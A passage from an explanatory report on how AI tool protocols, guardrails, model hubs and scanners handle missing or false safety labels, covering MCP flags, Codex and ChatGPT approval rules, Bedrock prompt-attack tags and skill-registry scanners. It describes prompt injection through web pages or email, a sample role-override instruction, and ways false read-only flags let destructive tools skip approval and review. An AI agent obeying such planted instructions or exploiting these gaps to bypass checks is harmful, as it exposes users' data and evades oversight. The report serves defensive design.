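The researchers disclosed six flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops. Several arose because the loader checked one part of a model's description but acted on another, or allowed too much when turning the description into working code. Two were closer to the faults in picklescan, in that the file's type determined which protections applied and the user received no warning. Keras ignored its safe mode for models in an older format, and one Skops function switched to an unprotected loader when a file was not in the expected format.

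The maintainers fixed both. Keras 3.11.3 extended safe mode to the older format, and Skops 0.13.0 uses the unprotected loader only if the user explicitly allows it. The Skops developers worked with the researchers on the fixes, and had already warned in their documentation that the library might contain unresolved security problems.

Google's security team, which receives reports for Keras, initially declined to fix the safe-mode fault. It said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code. The Keras team then accepted the report and fixed the fault. Google's position is a reasonable warning that a loader can offer only limited protection, but it is hard to reconcile with the name "safe mode".

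A security fix protects only the people who install it. Digregorio and colleagues found that, after Keras released important security fixes, versions from 2023 still had many more downloads than most newer ones. They did not treat the download counts as a rigorous measure of how many users were exposed.

### How users respond to the word "safe"

The researchers also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 specialised in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity.

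Participants rated their comfort with loading a shared Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8, four of whom were cybersecurity specialists. PyTorch's option to load only weights had a smaller effect, raising average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0 and reducing the number worried about code from 28 to 13. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the setting's name may explain part of the difference, although participants also knew that the PyTorch option required them to get the model's code separately.

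Thirty-nine of the 53 survey participants said a hub with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable loading a shared model. A false "Safe" label could do more harm than no label, because it may remove a user's reason for caution. However, the survey recorded what people said about example code, not what they did with real models. The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, and describe the results as indicative rather than representative of the whole field.

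## What specifications and product documents say happens by default

A "Safe" badge or a read-only flag protects users only if the software that reads it handles missing or false labels sensibly. Specifications and product documents are good evidence of how designers want that software to behave, but weaker evidence of how it behaves in practice. For example, an earlier version of OpenAI's coding agent treated unlabelled tools in nearly the opposite way from the standard it implemented.

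### The four MCP flags

As Dumbris explains in *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the proposal that brought tool annotations into the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2025. A server's author can give each tool a display title and four true-or-false flags. The table shows the defaults from a March 2026 post on the MCP project's blog.

| Flag | Question it answers | Answer assumed if the flag is missing |
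|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | If it makes changes, can it destroy something as well as add to it? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same inputs? | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with things outside its own closed domain? | Yes |

A tool that adds a note to a file is neither read-only nor destructive. It isn't idempotent either, because a second call would add the note again. A web search is read-only because it changes nothing, and open-world because it can return text that a stranger wrote. The read-only, destructive and idempotent flags mostly help a client decide, before a call, whether to ask the user. The open-world flag also matters after the call, when the client decides how far to trust the result.

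A client should therefore presume that an unlabelled tool can change or destroy data and interact with outside systems. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of fail-safe default. It ensures that the user sees a prompt when a tool is dangerous, though it also produces unnecessary prompts for harmless tools. The presumption matters a great deal because many developers leave out the flags, which the designers made optional to keep servers easy to write.

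However, the standard doesn't require a client to act on the presumption by asking anyone. Under the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, there "should" always be a person who can deny a tool call, and clients "should" ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. In technical standards, "should" allows exceptions for good reason, so a client that runs every tool without asking may still conform.

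The rule against trusting flags from untrusted servers is mandatory, but each client decides which servers to trust. According to the project's blog, most clients treat any installed server as trusted. With these clients, someone who installs an unfamiliar server to try it out is also trusting its flags, perhaps without realising it.

### Whether an untrusted flag is worth having

During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it knew to be untrustworthy. Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title, and especially the flags that describe what a tool does.

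Hosmer's rule is safe because the defaults are cautious. A client that ignores a server's flags treats all of that server's tools as unlabelled, so it assumes the worst of each one. The disadvantage is that users have to approve every search and lookup, and they may start approving requests without reading them.

As a compromise, the project's specification describes every annotation as a hint, requires clients to distrust hints by default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. Some official documentation is still closer to Hosmer's position. The reference page for the project's Java software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

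Taken literally, that is stricter than safety requires. If a client accepts an untrusted server's flag marking a tool as destructive, the only effect is one more prompt. Accepting a read-only flag is riskier because it removes a check. A client could therefore accept flags that add checks from anyone, and require trust only for flags that remove them. This would help mainly with honest authors, since a hostile one would leave out the destructive flag.

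The project's blog distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which are enforced. It argues that if a label is valuable only when it is true, it should be a contract, enforced in the system that grants permissions, the connection between the programs, or the environment in which the tool runs. For example, a network block can guarantee that a tool won't send data out, but a flag can't.

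By that test, the read-only flag looks like a contract in its most common use, because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the tool really is read-only. MCP's request headers are an enforceable label, because the server receives both the header and the body and must reject a mismatch. A client has nothing in the tool's definition to compare the read-only flag with, so it would have to monitor or restrict what the tool does.

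### Proposals for more flags

In March 2026 the blog listed five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Two were drafts, one on trust and data sensitivity and the other on governance and the user interface. Three were at an earlier stage, and each would have added a single flag, for unsafe output, secrets or trust. GitHub and OpenAI developed the trust and sensitivity proposal together after finding gaps in the existing flags when they ran MCP in their own products.

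Several of the proposals respond to a danger that no flag on a single tool can describe. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three may follow instructions hidden in a web page or email and send private data to whoever wrote them. The risk of a tool that searches a user's email therefore depends on which other tools the agent has, much as the harmless sentence and harmless photograph suggest a risk of suicide only when combined.

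With suitable labels, a client could choose checks based on what had already happened in the session as well as on the next tool's label. For example, once the agent had read untrusted content, the client could require approval for any tool that can send data out. This approach would still depend on honest labels, and it would not make the model better at recognising hidden instructions.

Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because it wasn't clear what a client would do differently with the new labels. The blog made this the first question to ask of any proposal, and suggested that companies try new labels in a private field before asking for a standard field. Off-the-shelf clients would ignore a private field, so a trial could work only where one organisation controls both the server and the client.

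An interest group led by engineers from GitHub and OpenAI has taken up the question, though it can only make recommendations and can't change the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) counts six proposals and lists four for discussion, all of them drafts. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new tool annotation in the July 2026 revision, so none of the proposed flags had entered MCP by then.

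The group is also considering whether to let flags change between calls. This could help with one of the specification's examples, a tool that runs database queries and may read data in one call and delete it in the next. A fixed flag has to describe the worst case, so an honest author can't mark the tool as read-only, and a cautious client will ask about every lookup.

### Approval rules in ChatGPT and Codex

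OpenAI documents two products that read these flags. One is ChatGPT's developer mode, which treats any tool without the read-only flag as able to write and by default asks the user to confirm write actions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*. The MCP standard also presumes that a tool without the flag can write, but it only recommends a confirmation prompt. The user can have ChatGPT remember an approval for one tool until the conversation ends or the user refreshes it.

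OpenAI's help page *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, which describes a later interface, is less definite. ChatGPT "may ask" before it writes or modifies something, depending on the app's permissions, the context and the possible impact, and it may block some especially risky actions. Considering more than a tool's flag is sensible, because the server's author doesn't control all of that information. But the page gives no firm rule for an unlabelled tool, so an administrator can't use it to determine whether ChatGPT will ask before a particular call.

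The same page describes a protection against labels that change after approval. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time. When an administrator approves a server for a company's ChatGPT workspace, ChatGPT keeps a frozen copy of the server's tools and their inputs, and later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews them. In Enterprise and Education workspaces, new actions are off by default. If the live server no longer matches the copy, calls may fail. This protection detects changes to a tool's definition but not changes in how the tool behaves under the same definition.

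According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, can ask for approval when a tool is labelled as having side effects. It always asks when a tool is flagged as destructive, even if the tool is also flagged as read-only. These rules don't guarantee a prompt for a tool with no labels.

Older Codex code shows how such a rule can reverse the standard's default. The lines replaced by *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* required approval only if a server had explicitly marked a tool as not read-only and also as destructive or open-world. The test therefore did not require approval for a tool with no flags. If the code had first applied the MCP defaults, which treat an unflagged tool as not read-only, destructive and open-world, the same test would have required approval.

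In July 2026 Codex gained a setting called "writes". Vaughan explains in *The Writes Mode* (2026) that users had previously chosen between a prompt for every tool call and prompts only for calls with risk flags. The new setting runs a tool without asking if the tool's own metadata marks it as read-only, and prompts the user before running any other tool, including unlabelled ones. Codex doesn't check that the read-only label is accurate, so in *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (2026) Vaughan advises companies to combine the setting with a list of approved servers, automated review and a sandbox that limits what the agent's commands can reach.

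Automated review would not help much with a false read-only flag. OpenAI's reviewer, a second AI agent, examines only actions that already need approval, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* confirms that a tool call within the allowed policy goes ahead without review. Under the "writes" setting, calls to a destructive tool marked only as read-only would never reach the reviewer. A sandbox doesn't depend on the flag, but a sandbox on the user's machine can't restrain a server running on somebody else's. The list of approved servers is therefore the main protection against a remote server that sends false metadata.

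Codex by default denies any action that reaches the reviewer. It blocks the action if the review fails to start, breaks off or returns something unreadable. If the review times out, Codex reports this separately and still doesn't run the action. Some model scanners, by contrast, let files through when a check ends without a verdict. The weak point in Codex is the earlier decision about whether to request a review.

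Clients that prompt users about unlabelled tools also give server authors a reason to label them. In May 2026 the developer jluocsa (2026) proposed an automatic test for GitHub's MCP server that fails if any tool leaves the read-only flag unset, and all 97 tools passed. The test makes authors choose a value, but it can't check whether that value is correct.

### Two defaults in one guardrail

In Amazon Bedrock, the developer who sets up the guardrail usually also writes the tags, so mistakes are a bigger worry than deceit. Tags matter when an application sends a prompt to a model through InvokeModel or InvokeModelWithResponseStream, where only the prompt-attack filter skips an untagged prompt. Another call, Converse, has a separate field for marking the parts to check.

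This is because the prompt-attack filter has to distinguish the developer's text from the user's. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a developer who tells a model that it is a polite banking assistant. A user trying to override this might tell the model that it is a chemistry expert. The two instructions look alike, so a filter that checked both could block the developer's own. A filter for violent content doesn't need this distinction, because violent content is unwelcome whoever wrote it.

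A missing tag therefore leads to more checking in one case and none in the other. Skipping the prompt-attack filter avoids false alarms, but it also leaves a developer who switches the filter on and forgets the tags with no protection from it. AWS deals with this by telling developers that they must always use tags with these calls. Rejecting any untagged request while the filter is on would be safer. Some applications would break when first tested, but their developers would quickly find out why.

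Tags also save money and time, because the guardrail reads less text. AWS suggests developers may want to leave out their own instructions, search results from trusted sources, and earlier conversation that the guardrail may already have evaluated. Skipping earlier conversation relies on remembering the result of an earlier check, which Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to treat sceptically. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, according to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, so a message that passed last month might not pass today.

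For most filters, a misplaced tag is worse than no tag, because if only the user's latest question is tagged, those filters skip the rest of the prompt. The guardrail also evaluates the model's reply, so it may still catch harmful text that results from an unchecked part of the prompt. This helps less when an injected instruction makes an agent do something harmful while its written reply looks ordinary.

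The random string that AWS recommends adding to each request's tags can be 1 to 20 letters and digits long. If the string is case-sensitive, one character allows 62 possibilities, while 20 allow about 7 × 10³⁵. A very short string therefore fits the format but leaves the tags easy to guess.

### Which files Hugging Face scans

Each of Hugging Face's scans covers a different set of files, according to its documents. ClamAV runs on every file at each commit, according to the page on malware scanning. The hub's own import scan covers files named "pytorch_model.bin" and "any other pickled file", according to the page on pickle. JFrog's scanner covers model files, and Protect AI's covers files in public repositories.

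In October 2025 the hub added results from VirusTotal. Its announcement, *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, by xcid and bquintero, promised continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. VirusTotal (2025) said the aim was to help users understand a file's risks before downloading it.

The ClamAV scan covers every file, so no label can prevent it. The import scan is more selective. According to the page, it includes "any other pickled file", which depends on a file's real type, so the hub has to recognise every pickle. The page doesn't explain how it does so. The hub flagged or passed over Digregorio and colleagues' uploads depending on their extensions, which shows that the import scan didn't always cover every pickle.

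According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, Xray, the scanning product JFrog sells to companies, uses both a file's opening bytes and its extension to identify nine types of model, including pickle, PyTorch and GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers. Because the list is published, customers can see which types are missing and decide whether to hold those files. Skops, whose files Hugging Face marked "Safe" when no scanner supported them, is not on the list.

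Hugging Face presents its scans as advisory. If a scan finds a file unsafe, the hub shows visitors a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. The documentation describes the pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves it to users to check whether a file is safe. A company that wants default-deny therefore has to enforce it itself by refusing files until the results it needs have arrived.

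The page on pickle proposes a stricter rule, under which the hub would keep a list of permitted imports and flag any file that imported anything else. This would help with the many picklescan faults that came from an incomplete blocklist, but it would not help when the hub failed to recognise a file as pickle.

### The documented defaults side by side

The table combines these rules. Its last column is inferred from how each product uses the label, because the documents describe missing labels more often than false ones.

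| Product | Label | Who supplies it | If the label is absent | If the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP standard | Read-only flag | Server's author | Client presumes that the tool can change and destroy things | A client that trusts the server may skip approval |
| ChatGPT developer mode | Read-only flag | Server's author | Tool counts as a write action and needs confirmation by default | A writing tool can avoid the confirmation |
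| Codex, "writes" setting | Read-only flag | Server's author | Codex asks for approval | A writing tool runs without approval, unless it also carries the destructive flag |
| Codex, prompts for risk flags only | Risk flags | Server's author | No documented promise of a prompt | A risky tool marked as safe runs without approval |
| Bedrock, most filters | Input tags | Application's developer | Filters read the whole prompt | Filters skip whatever is outside the tags |
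| Bedrock, prompt-attack filter | Input tags | Application's developer | Filter doesn't run on the two calls concerned | Filter skips attacks outside the tags |
| Hugging Face import scan | File format | Uploader | Antivirus still runs; no published rule for the import scan | Import scan may not run, though other scanners may catch the file |

Most of the rows list a cautious default for missing labels, which designers can set without knowing anything about the item. None lists a reliable response to false labels, which designers can detect only with a second source of information, such as the file's bytes or a record of what the tool did.

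The documents also go out of date at different speeds. OpenAI's developer-mode guide says Pro and Plus subscribers have full read and write access, while its help page limits full access to business and education customers and gives Pro subscribers read access only. Hugging Face's page on pickle lists two kinds of scan, but the hub's other pages describe more. An administrator can test how a particular client treats unlabelled tools by connecting a harmless one and seeing whether the client asks for confirmation before running it.

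## Measurements of missing and wrong labels in use

An MCP client that follows the standard's defaults treats a tool without safety flags as dangerous. How many unnecessary prompts its users see depends partly on how many tools lack flags, and their protection depends on how many flags are false. Several research teams measured how common missing and false flags were in 2026. Other teams compared scanners on the same items, or tested whether model names and labels on AI-generated media were accurate.

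### How many tools have no safety flags

An MCP server lists its tools only when a client connects, so researchers have to get servers running before they can count flags. Many choose popular servers or ones they know will work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took a random sample instead. The official registry held 24,135 servers in August 2026. Of these, 7,258 were active, ran on the user's computer and came from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Afsar drew 400 using a published random seed, so that others can repeat the draw. Afsar then tried to start each server once, without repairing anything or supplying passwords.

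Of the 400 servers, 195 ran, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two were no longer available. The working servers advertised 2,766 tools, and 1,626 of these (58.8%) had no safety flags. In an earlier hand-picked set of 24 servers, 16 ran and 41.5% of the tools had no flags.

Hand-picked samples overstate how often tools are flagged because curators tend to choose reference servers, which serve as examples for other developers and usually have flags. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the hand-picked figure comes from only 16 servers with about 200 tools. Of the 194 servers in the random sample that offered any tools, 72 had flags on every tool and 122 had none, so a single large server can shift the percentage a lot in a small set. This pattern also suggests that a missing flag reflects the server author's habits more than the tool itself.

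Servers of the kind that Afsar tested make up less than a third of the registry, and their share is falling as more developers host servers online. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists from all 9,234 online servers in July 2026, and 4,838 returned a total of 98,291 tools. Only 26.0% of these tools had no flags, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and had set all four flags on every one. Without that publisher, the share with no flags was 47.2%, much closer to Afsar's figure.

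A flag can also be present but uninformative. Servers included the destructive flag on 65.8% of the tools, but the flag means nothing on a tool that is also marked read-only. Only 12.9% of tools had a destructive flag that applied, and 3.1% were marked as able to destroy something. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a flag is weak evidence that anyone chose its value. A count of missing flags may therefore understate how many tools lack a deliberately chosen label.

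### Whether clients act on the flags

Missing and false flags affect users only if the client reads them. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the default behaviour of 41 popular open-source clients (25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents). They had an AI coding agent trace how each client's code handles an ordinary tool call. A second agent, from another company, repeated the trace on 20 of the clients and got the same result for each.

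By default, 32 of the 41 clients ran the tool without an approval step. In 39 of the 41, a destructive flag made no difference, because the client either asked for approval with or without the flag or never asked. The two exceptions were Codex, which uses the flags to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code, which leaves that decision to a language model. VS Code ignores the destructive flag but skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. So in most of these clients, a false flag cannot cause a check to be skipped.

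Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every client asked for approval before running any tool not marked as read-only or non-destructive. They identified 269 destructive tools in a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the registry and paired each tool with each client. The tool would run without enforced approval in 74.9% of pairs under current defaults and in 5.4% under the stricter rule. In the remaining 5.4%, the tool has no confirmation step of its own and carries a flag marking it as safe. The 5.4% figure is probably the closest available estimate of how often dangerous tools have false safety flags.

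The estimate could be too low or too high. The program that selected candidate tools missed many destructive ones, and including them raises the figure to at least 10.6%. But language models classified the tools as destructive or not, and two people who checked 60 of these classifications disagreed with five. In all five, the models had classified a tool as destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as one that renames a project. An author could honestly mark such a tool as non-destructive.

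The stricter rule would also prompt users much more often. Among tools that had looked risky but turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the client or server asks the user would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%. Better labelling of harmless tools could reduce the higher figure.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

An AI model chooses tools mainly by reading their descriptions, so a false description can mislead it even if the client ignores the flags. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python. They count a tool as inconsistent if

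Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim,

where Φ_claim and Φ_act are the functions that the tool claims and actually has, and Ψ_claim and Ψ_act are the side effects that it declares and actually causes. The first condition covers errors in both directions, so a tool that does less than it promises is inconsistent. The second covers only effects that the description leaves out. A description that warns of an effect that never happens does not meet it.

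The researchers built a checker that collects a tool's code and asks a language model whether the description matches it. The model's answer depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked whether the description and code were consistent, the model found only 47% of the mismatches in a set of 400 human-labelled tools. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all of the mismatches, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. The checker therefore asks both questions and uses a third prompt to settle any disagreement.

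It found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the total. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare, so the rate among those with descriptions was 11.2%. About 75% of the inconsistent tools had misdescribed functions, and about 25% had undeclared side effects. The most common fault, in 35% of cases, was describing a function that the code lacked. One tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order directly. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

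The 400 labelled tools consisted of 200 that the checker had called inconsistent and 200 that it had called consistent. It was wrong about eight of the tools it called inconsistent and five of those it called consistent. The missed mismatches affect the total more because the checker cleared far more tools than it flagged. If the same rates hold throughout, about 76 of the 1,907 flagged tools were false alarms, and about 380 of the 15,123 cleared tools were missed mismatches. The real mismatch rate among tools with descriptions would then be about 13%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five observed misses.

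Shi and colleagues stress that many mismatches can arise without an attacker. A developer may change the code without updating the description, or describe a feature and never build it. Two patterns in the data fit this explanation. Eight percent of servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, and on servers with more than one inconsistent tool, about two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common type of fault. Repeated habits or copied templates could easily produce both patterns, but so could a dishonest author. The patterns therefore make carelessness more plausible but don't show how much of the problem it explains.

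The study examined names, descriptions and input specifications but not safety flags, so the 9.93% figure is not an estimate of how many flags are wrong. The nearest equivalent to a false read-only flag is an undeclared side effect, which was the main fault in about 470 tools, or 2.8% of those with descriptions. But this group also includes tools that use excessive computing power or send data elsewhere, and a read-only flag on such tools can still be accurate.

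Two existing security scanners for MCP servers flagged 50 and 21 of the 197 confirmed mismatches, though they were designed to find other problems. Servers may not even check the format of metadata. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that all 32 public servers that responded to its test accepted two malformed metadata fields.

### Scanners that disagree about the same item

A registry can scan items itself instead of relying on their descriptions. A router's choice of scanner matters more if scanners often disagree. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. ClawHub distributes skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with program files, that tell the agent how to do a task. One scanner uses a language model, another uses static analysis to look for suspicious patterns in text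 and code, and the third is VirusTotal.

All three scanners gave a verdict on 61,990 skills in June 2026. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874 of the skills. Nearly all its flags, and most of VirusTotal's, were "suspicious" rather than "malicious".

Disagreement alone does not show which scanner is right, so two people judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They decided whether each skill raised a concern that deserved human review, a much lower bar than whether it was malicious. The sample represented a pool of 276 skills, and the published rates imply that about 107 skills in that pool deserved review. The table uses those rates to estimate what each arrangement would flag.

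| Arrangement | Skills deserving review that it flags (of about 107) | Other skills that it flags (of about 169) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 65 (61%) | 32 (19%) |
| Static analysis | 23 (22%) | 8 (5%) |
| VirusTotal | 27 (25%) | 26 (15%) |
| All three; any flag counts | 70 (65%) | 52 (31%) |

Sending every skill to the same scanner would catch between 22% and 61% of those that deserved review, depending on the scanner. Even a router that always chose a scanner able to recognise the problem, where one existed, would catch only 65%, because all three scanners passed the other 35% as clean.

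Running all three scanners would catch about five more skills than the language-model scanner alone but would also wrongly flag about 20 more. Most of what the other two scanners added in this pool was false alarms, so the small overlap between scanners is not good evidence that each one finds dangers the others miss. The pool is small and includes only skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. The estimate of 61% for the language-model scanner has a 95% interval of 53% to 70%, and these rates may not apply to the whole registry.

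*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a separate dataset from the same registry, shows more clearly how the results vary with the type of danger. It contains results from static analysis, VirusTotal and SkillSpector for 67,453 skills, collected at the end of May 2026. SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the powers it asks for. The team came from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 skills were flagged by all three. The two studies cover many of the same skills, so their agreement on this point is not independent confirmation.

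The table compares the scanners with the registry's final verdict on each skill.

| Registry's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | SkillSpector flagged | At least one of three flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 206 | 150 (73%) | 14 (7%) | 156 (76%) |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 3,228 (13%) | 19,209 (75%) | 20,171 (79%) |
| Clean | 41,743 | 1,847 (4%) | 13,633 (33%) | 15,273 (37%) |

VirusTotal alone flagged nearly as many malicious skills as all three scanners together, and the same was true of SkillSpector for suspicious skills. A router could therefore do well with one scanner per skill if the kind of danger were known in advance, but identifying the danger is the purpose of scanning. File type is a poor substitute for that information because one skill can contain both risky instructions and malicious code.

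These percentages probably overstate how well the scanners identify dangerous skills. A language model gave the registry's verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so the table partly reflects how much weight the model gave each scanner. Koc and colleagues treat the verdicts as provisional labels and recommend human review of disputed cases. The low agreement between scanners is more reliable because it does not depend on the verdicts.

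### Paid services and the models they name

An AI model's name is also declared metadata. A developer may decide that an application needs no extra guardrail because the named model refused harmful requests in testing. If the service runs a different model, those tests may not apply. The WildGuard experiments showed that models differ widely in what they refuse.

Customers who use a model through a paid interface normally see only its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes why this makes it hard to detect when a provider substitutes a different model. The provider could use a compressed version, replace the model for only some requests, or serve the real model when it recognises a benchmark question. The provider may be trying to save computing costs rather than to harm anyone, but the substitution still makes the customer's tests unreliable.

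*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of unofficial resellers. It identified 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services. For each of the 24 combinations, they sent questions designed to distinguish models and compared the answers with those of known models.

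In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers most closely matched a model other than the one advertised. To measure the test's error rates, the researchers built six services whose real models they knew. The test wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At a 3% rate, about one of 24 honest services would be wrongly flagged, so false positives are very unlikely to explain all 11 results. The error rates might be higher on real services, which can alter prompts or settings in ways that the six test services did not.

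In four of the mismatches, the closest match was a model from a different company, such as a small open model in place of GPT-5. In another four, it was a newer or larger model from the same company, which is harder to explain as cost-cutting. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of which model is running but does not prove it or establish the seller's intent.

A correct name did not guarantee correct behaviour either. All three resellers passed the identity test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet its accuracy on a set of medical questions was 84% through Google's interface and about 37% through theirs. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have reduced the model's thinking time to save money. In safety tests using one type of attack, the model's average harmfulness score was 0.90 through the official interface and about 0.67 through the resellers, so someone who tested it through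 a reseller would have thought it safer than it was.

There is little evidence beyond those three resellers. The audit does not show how often the other 14 services substitute models, and it used the model developers' own interfaces as its baseline without testing them. Outside auditors may struggle to get better evidence, since *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on a model's outputs are often not robust against realistic substitution.

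### Origin labels on AI-generated media

Many image and video generators attach metadata that identifies their output as AI-made. A common format is C2PA, an industry specification for recording how a file was created and edited. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the metadata describes a file's history but does not prove that its content is true. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that nine social media platforms say they use such metadata or similar signals to label AI-generated posts automatically. Each platform then works like a router, deciding which posts need a notice for viewers.

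Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested whether Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI-generated content by uploading material from ten popular AI tools. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. The other 39% also had correct metadata, but the platforms failed to handle it properly. The platforms also commonly removed the signals after upload, so anyone who later downloads a file and checks its metadata may find nothing, even if its creator labelled it properly.

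An earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise, found that YouTube labelled about half of the test uploads, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%. The two tests used different AI tools and platforms, so the later test's higher figure does not necessarily mean that labelling improved.

The researchers also collected 10,722 public posts, and experts examined 500 of them for deepfakes, meaning realistic but artificial or manipulated content that viewers could mistake for authentic. Only 33% of the deepfakes had a platform-applied label. This is a weaker test of how platforms treat metadata, because nobody knows whether the original files had any. The experts also counted as deepfakes material made with conventional editing or computer graphics, which an AI generator would not have marked. The result still shows that a platform cannot treat missing metadata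 as evidence that a post is genuine.

Platforms can also wrongly label a person's work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered a way to appeal such labels. There is much less evidence about how often platforms mislabel human work, because the audits focused on unlabeled AI-generated material.

### Intent and harm

None of these measurements can reliably separate lies from mistakes. A false description looks the same in the code whether its author forgot to update it or wanted to mislead the model. Trofimov and Novikov explicitly decline to infer intent from the flags they counted. Evidence about intent would have to come from other sources, such as an author's messages or a series of changes with no innocent purpose. Some authors are certainly hostile. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by the company Koi Research that found 341 malicious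 skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, but that count does not show whether a false label helped any of them avoid a check.

Harm caused by a wrong label is equally hard to trace. An investigator would need to know what the label said, which checks the router skipped because of it, whether one of those checks would have caught the danger, and what happened afterwards. Outside researchers can usually see the label and sometimes the content, but the record of skipped checks, if it exists, is in the operator's private logs. Yao and colleagues come closest to connecting labels with checks, but they count possible combinations of tools and clients rather than real calls, so a combination that nobody uses counts as much as one that runs thousands of times a day.

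## Which design principles the evidence supports

Outsiders can rarely trace harm to a particular wrong label, so a designer has to judge a defence by the failures it stops in tests and incident reports, and by how many harmless items it also stops. On that basis, the evidence supports seven principles, some much more strongly than others.

### Infer the type from the content

A router can identify an item's type from its content and treat the label as possibly false, so that a wrong extension no longer keeps a file from the right scanner. This clearly helps with everyday files, since it raised the number reaching Gmail's specialised document scanners by 11%, and it takes only milliseconds per file.

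The sender still controls the content, and Nasr and colleagues misled Gmail's classifier 90% of the time before they hardened it. But misleading a classifier takes more skill than renaming a file, and misleading a hardened one takes much more.

A file can also have more than one true type, which is a harder problem. Such a file, called a polyglot, is valid in two or more formats, so what it does depends on the program that opens it. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, searched public threat reports and found 15 attacks that used polyglots. They also cite a test in which four commercial security products detected none of 199 malicious polyglots. A router that stops at the first matching format can identify that format correctly and still skip the checks that the file's other formats need.

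Koch and colleagues trained a classifier, PolyConv, to list every format in a file, so that a router can send the file to all the matching checks. Its F1 score for naming the formats was 99.47%, compared with 83.74% for the best existing tool. However, more than 95% of the test files were polyglots (files valid in more than one format), which are rare in ordinary traffic, so the score is a poor guide to how many ordinary files PolyConv would misread. It may also miss formats that were not in its training data.

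Inference offers less protection to AI agents, because a client can't inspect the code of a tool that runs on somebody else's server.

### Let a label add checks but never remove them

Treating a label as a claim doesn't mean ignoring it. Let i be the inferred type and B a baseline set of checks that every item receives. The router runs

B ∪ C(i) ∪ C(d),

which means every check that appears in at least one of the three sets. If the inferred type is right and the router's table for that type is complete, C(i) contains everything in R(t). A false label can then only add unnecessary checks. If the inferred type is wrong, an honest label would have supplied the missing checks and a false one doesn't. A false label can therefore still hide

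R(t) − (B ∪ C(i) ∪ C(d)),

the checks that the real type needs but that none of the three sets contains. To hide anything, it needs a second failure, either in the classifier or in the table.

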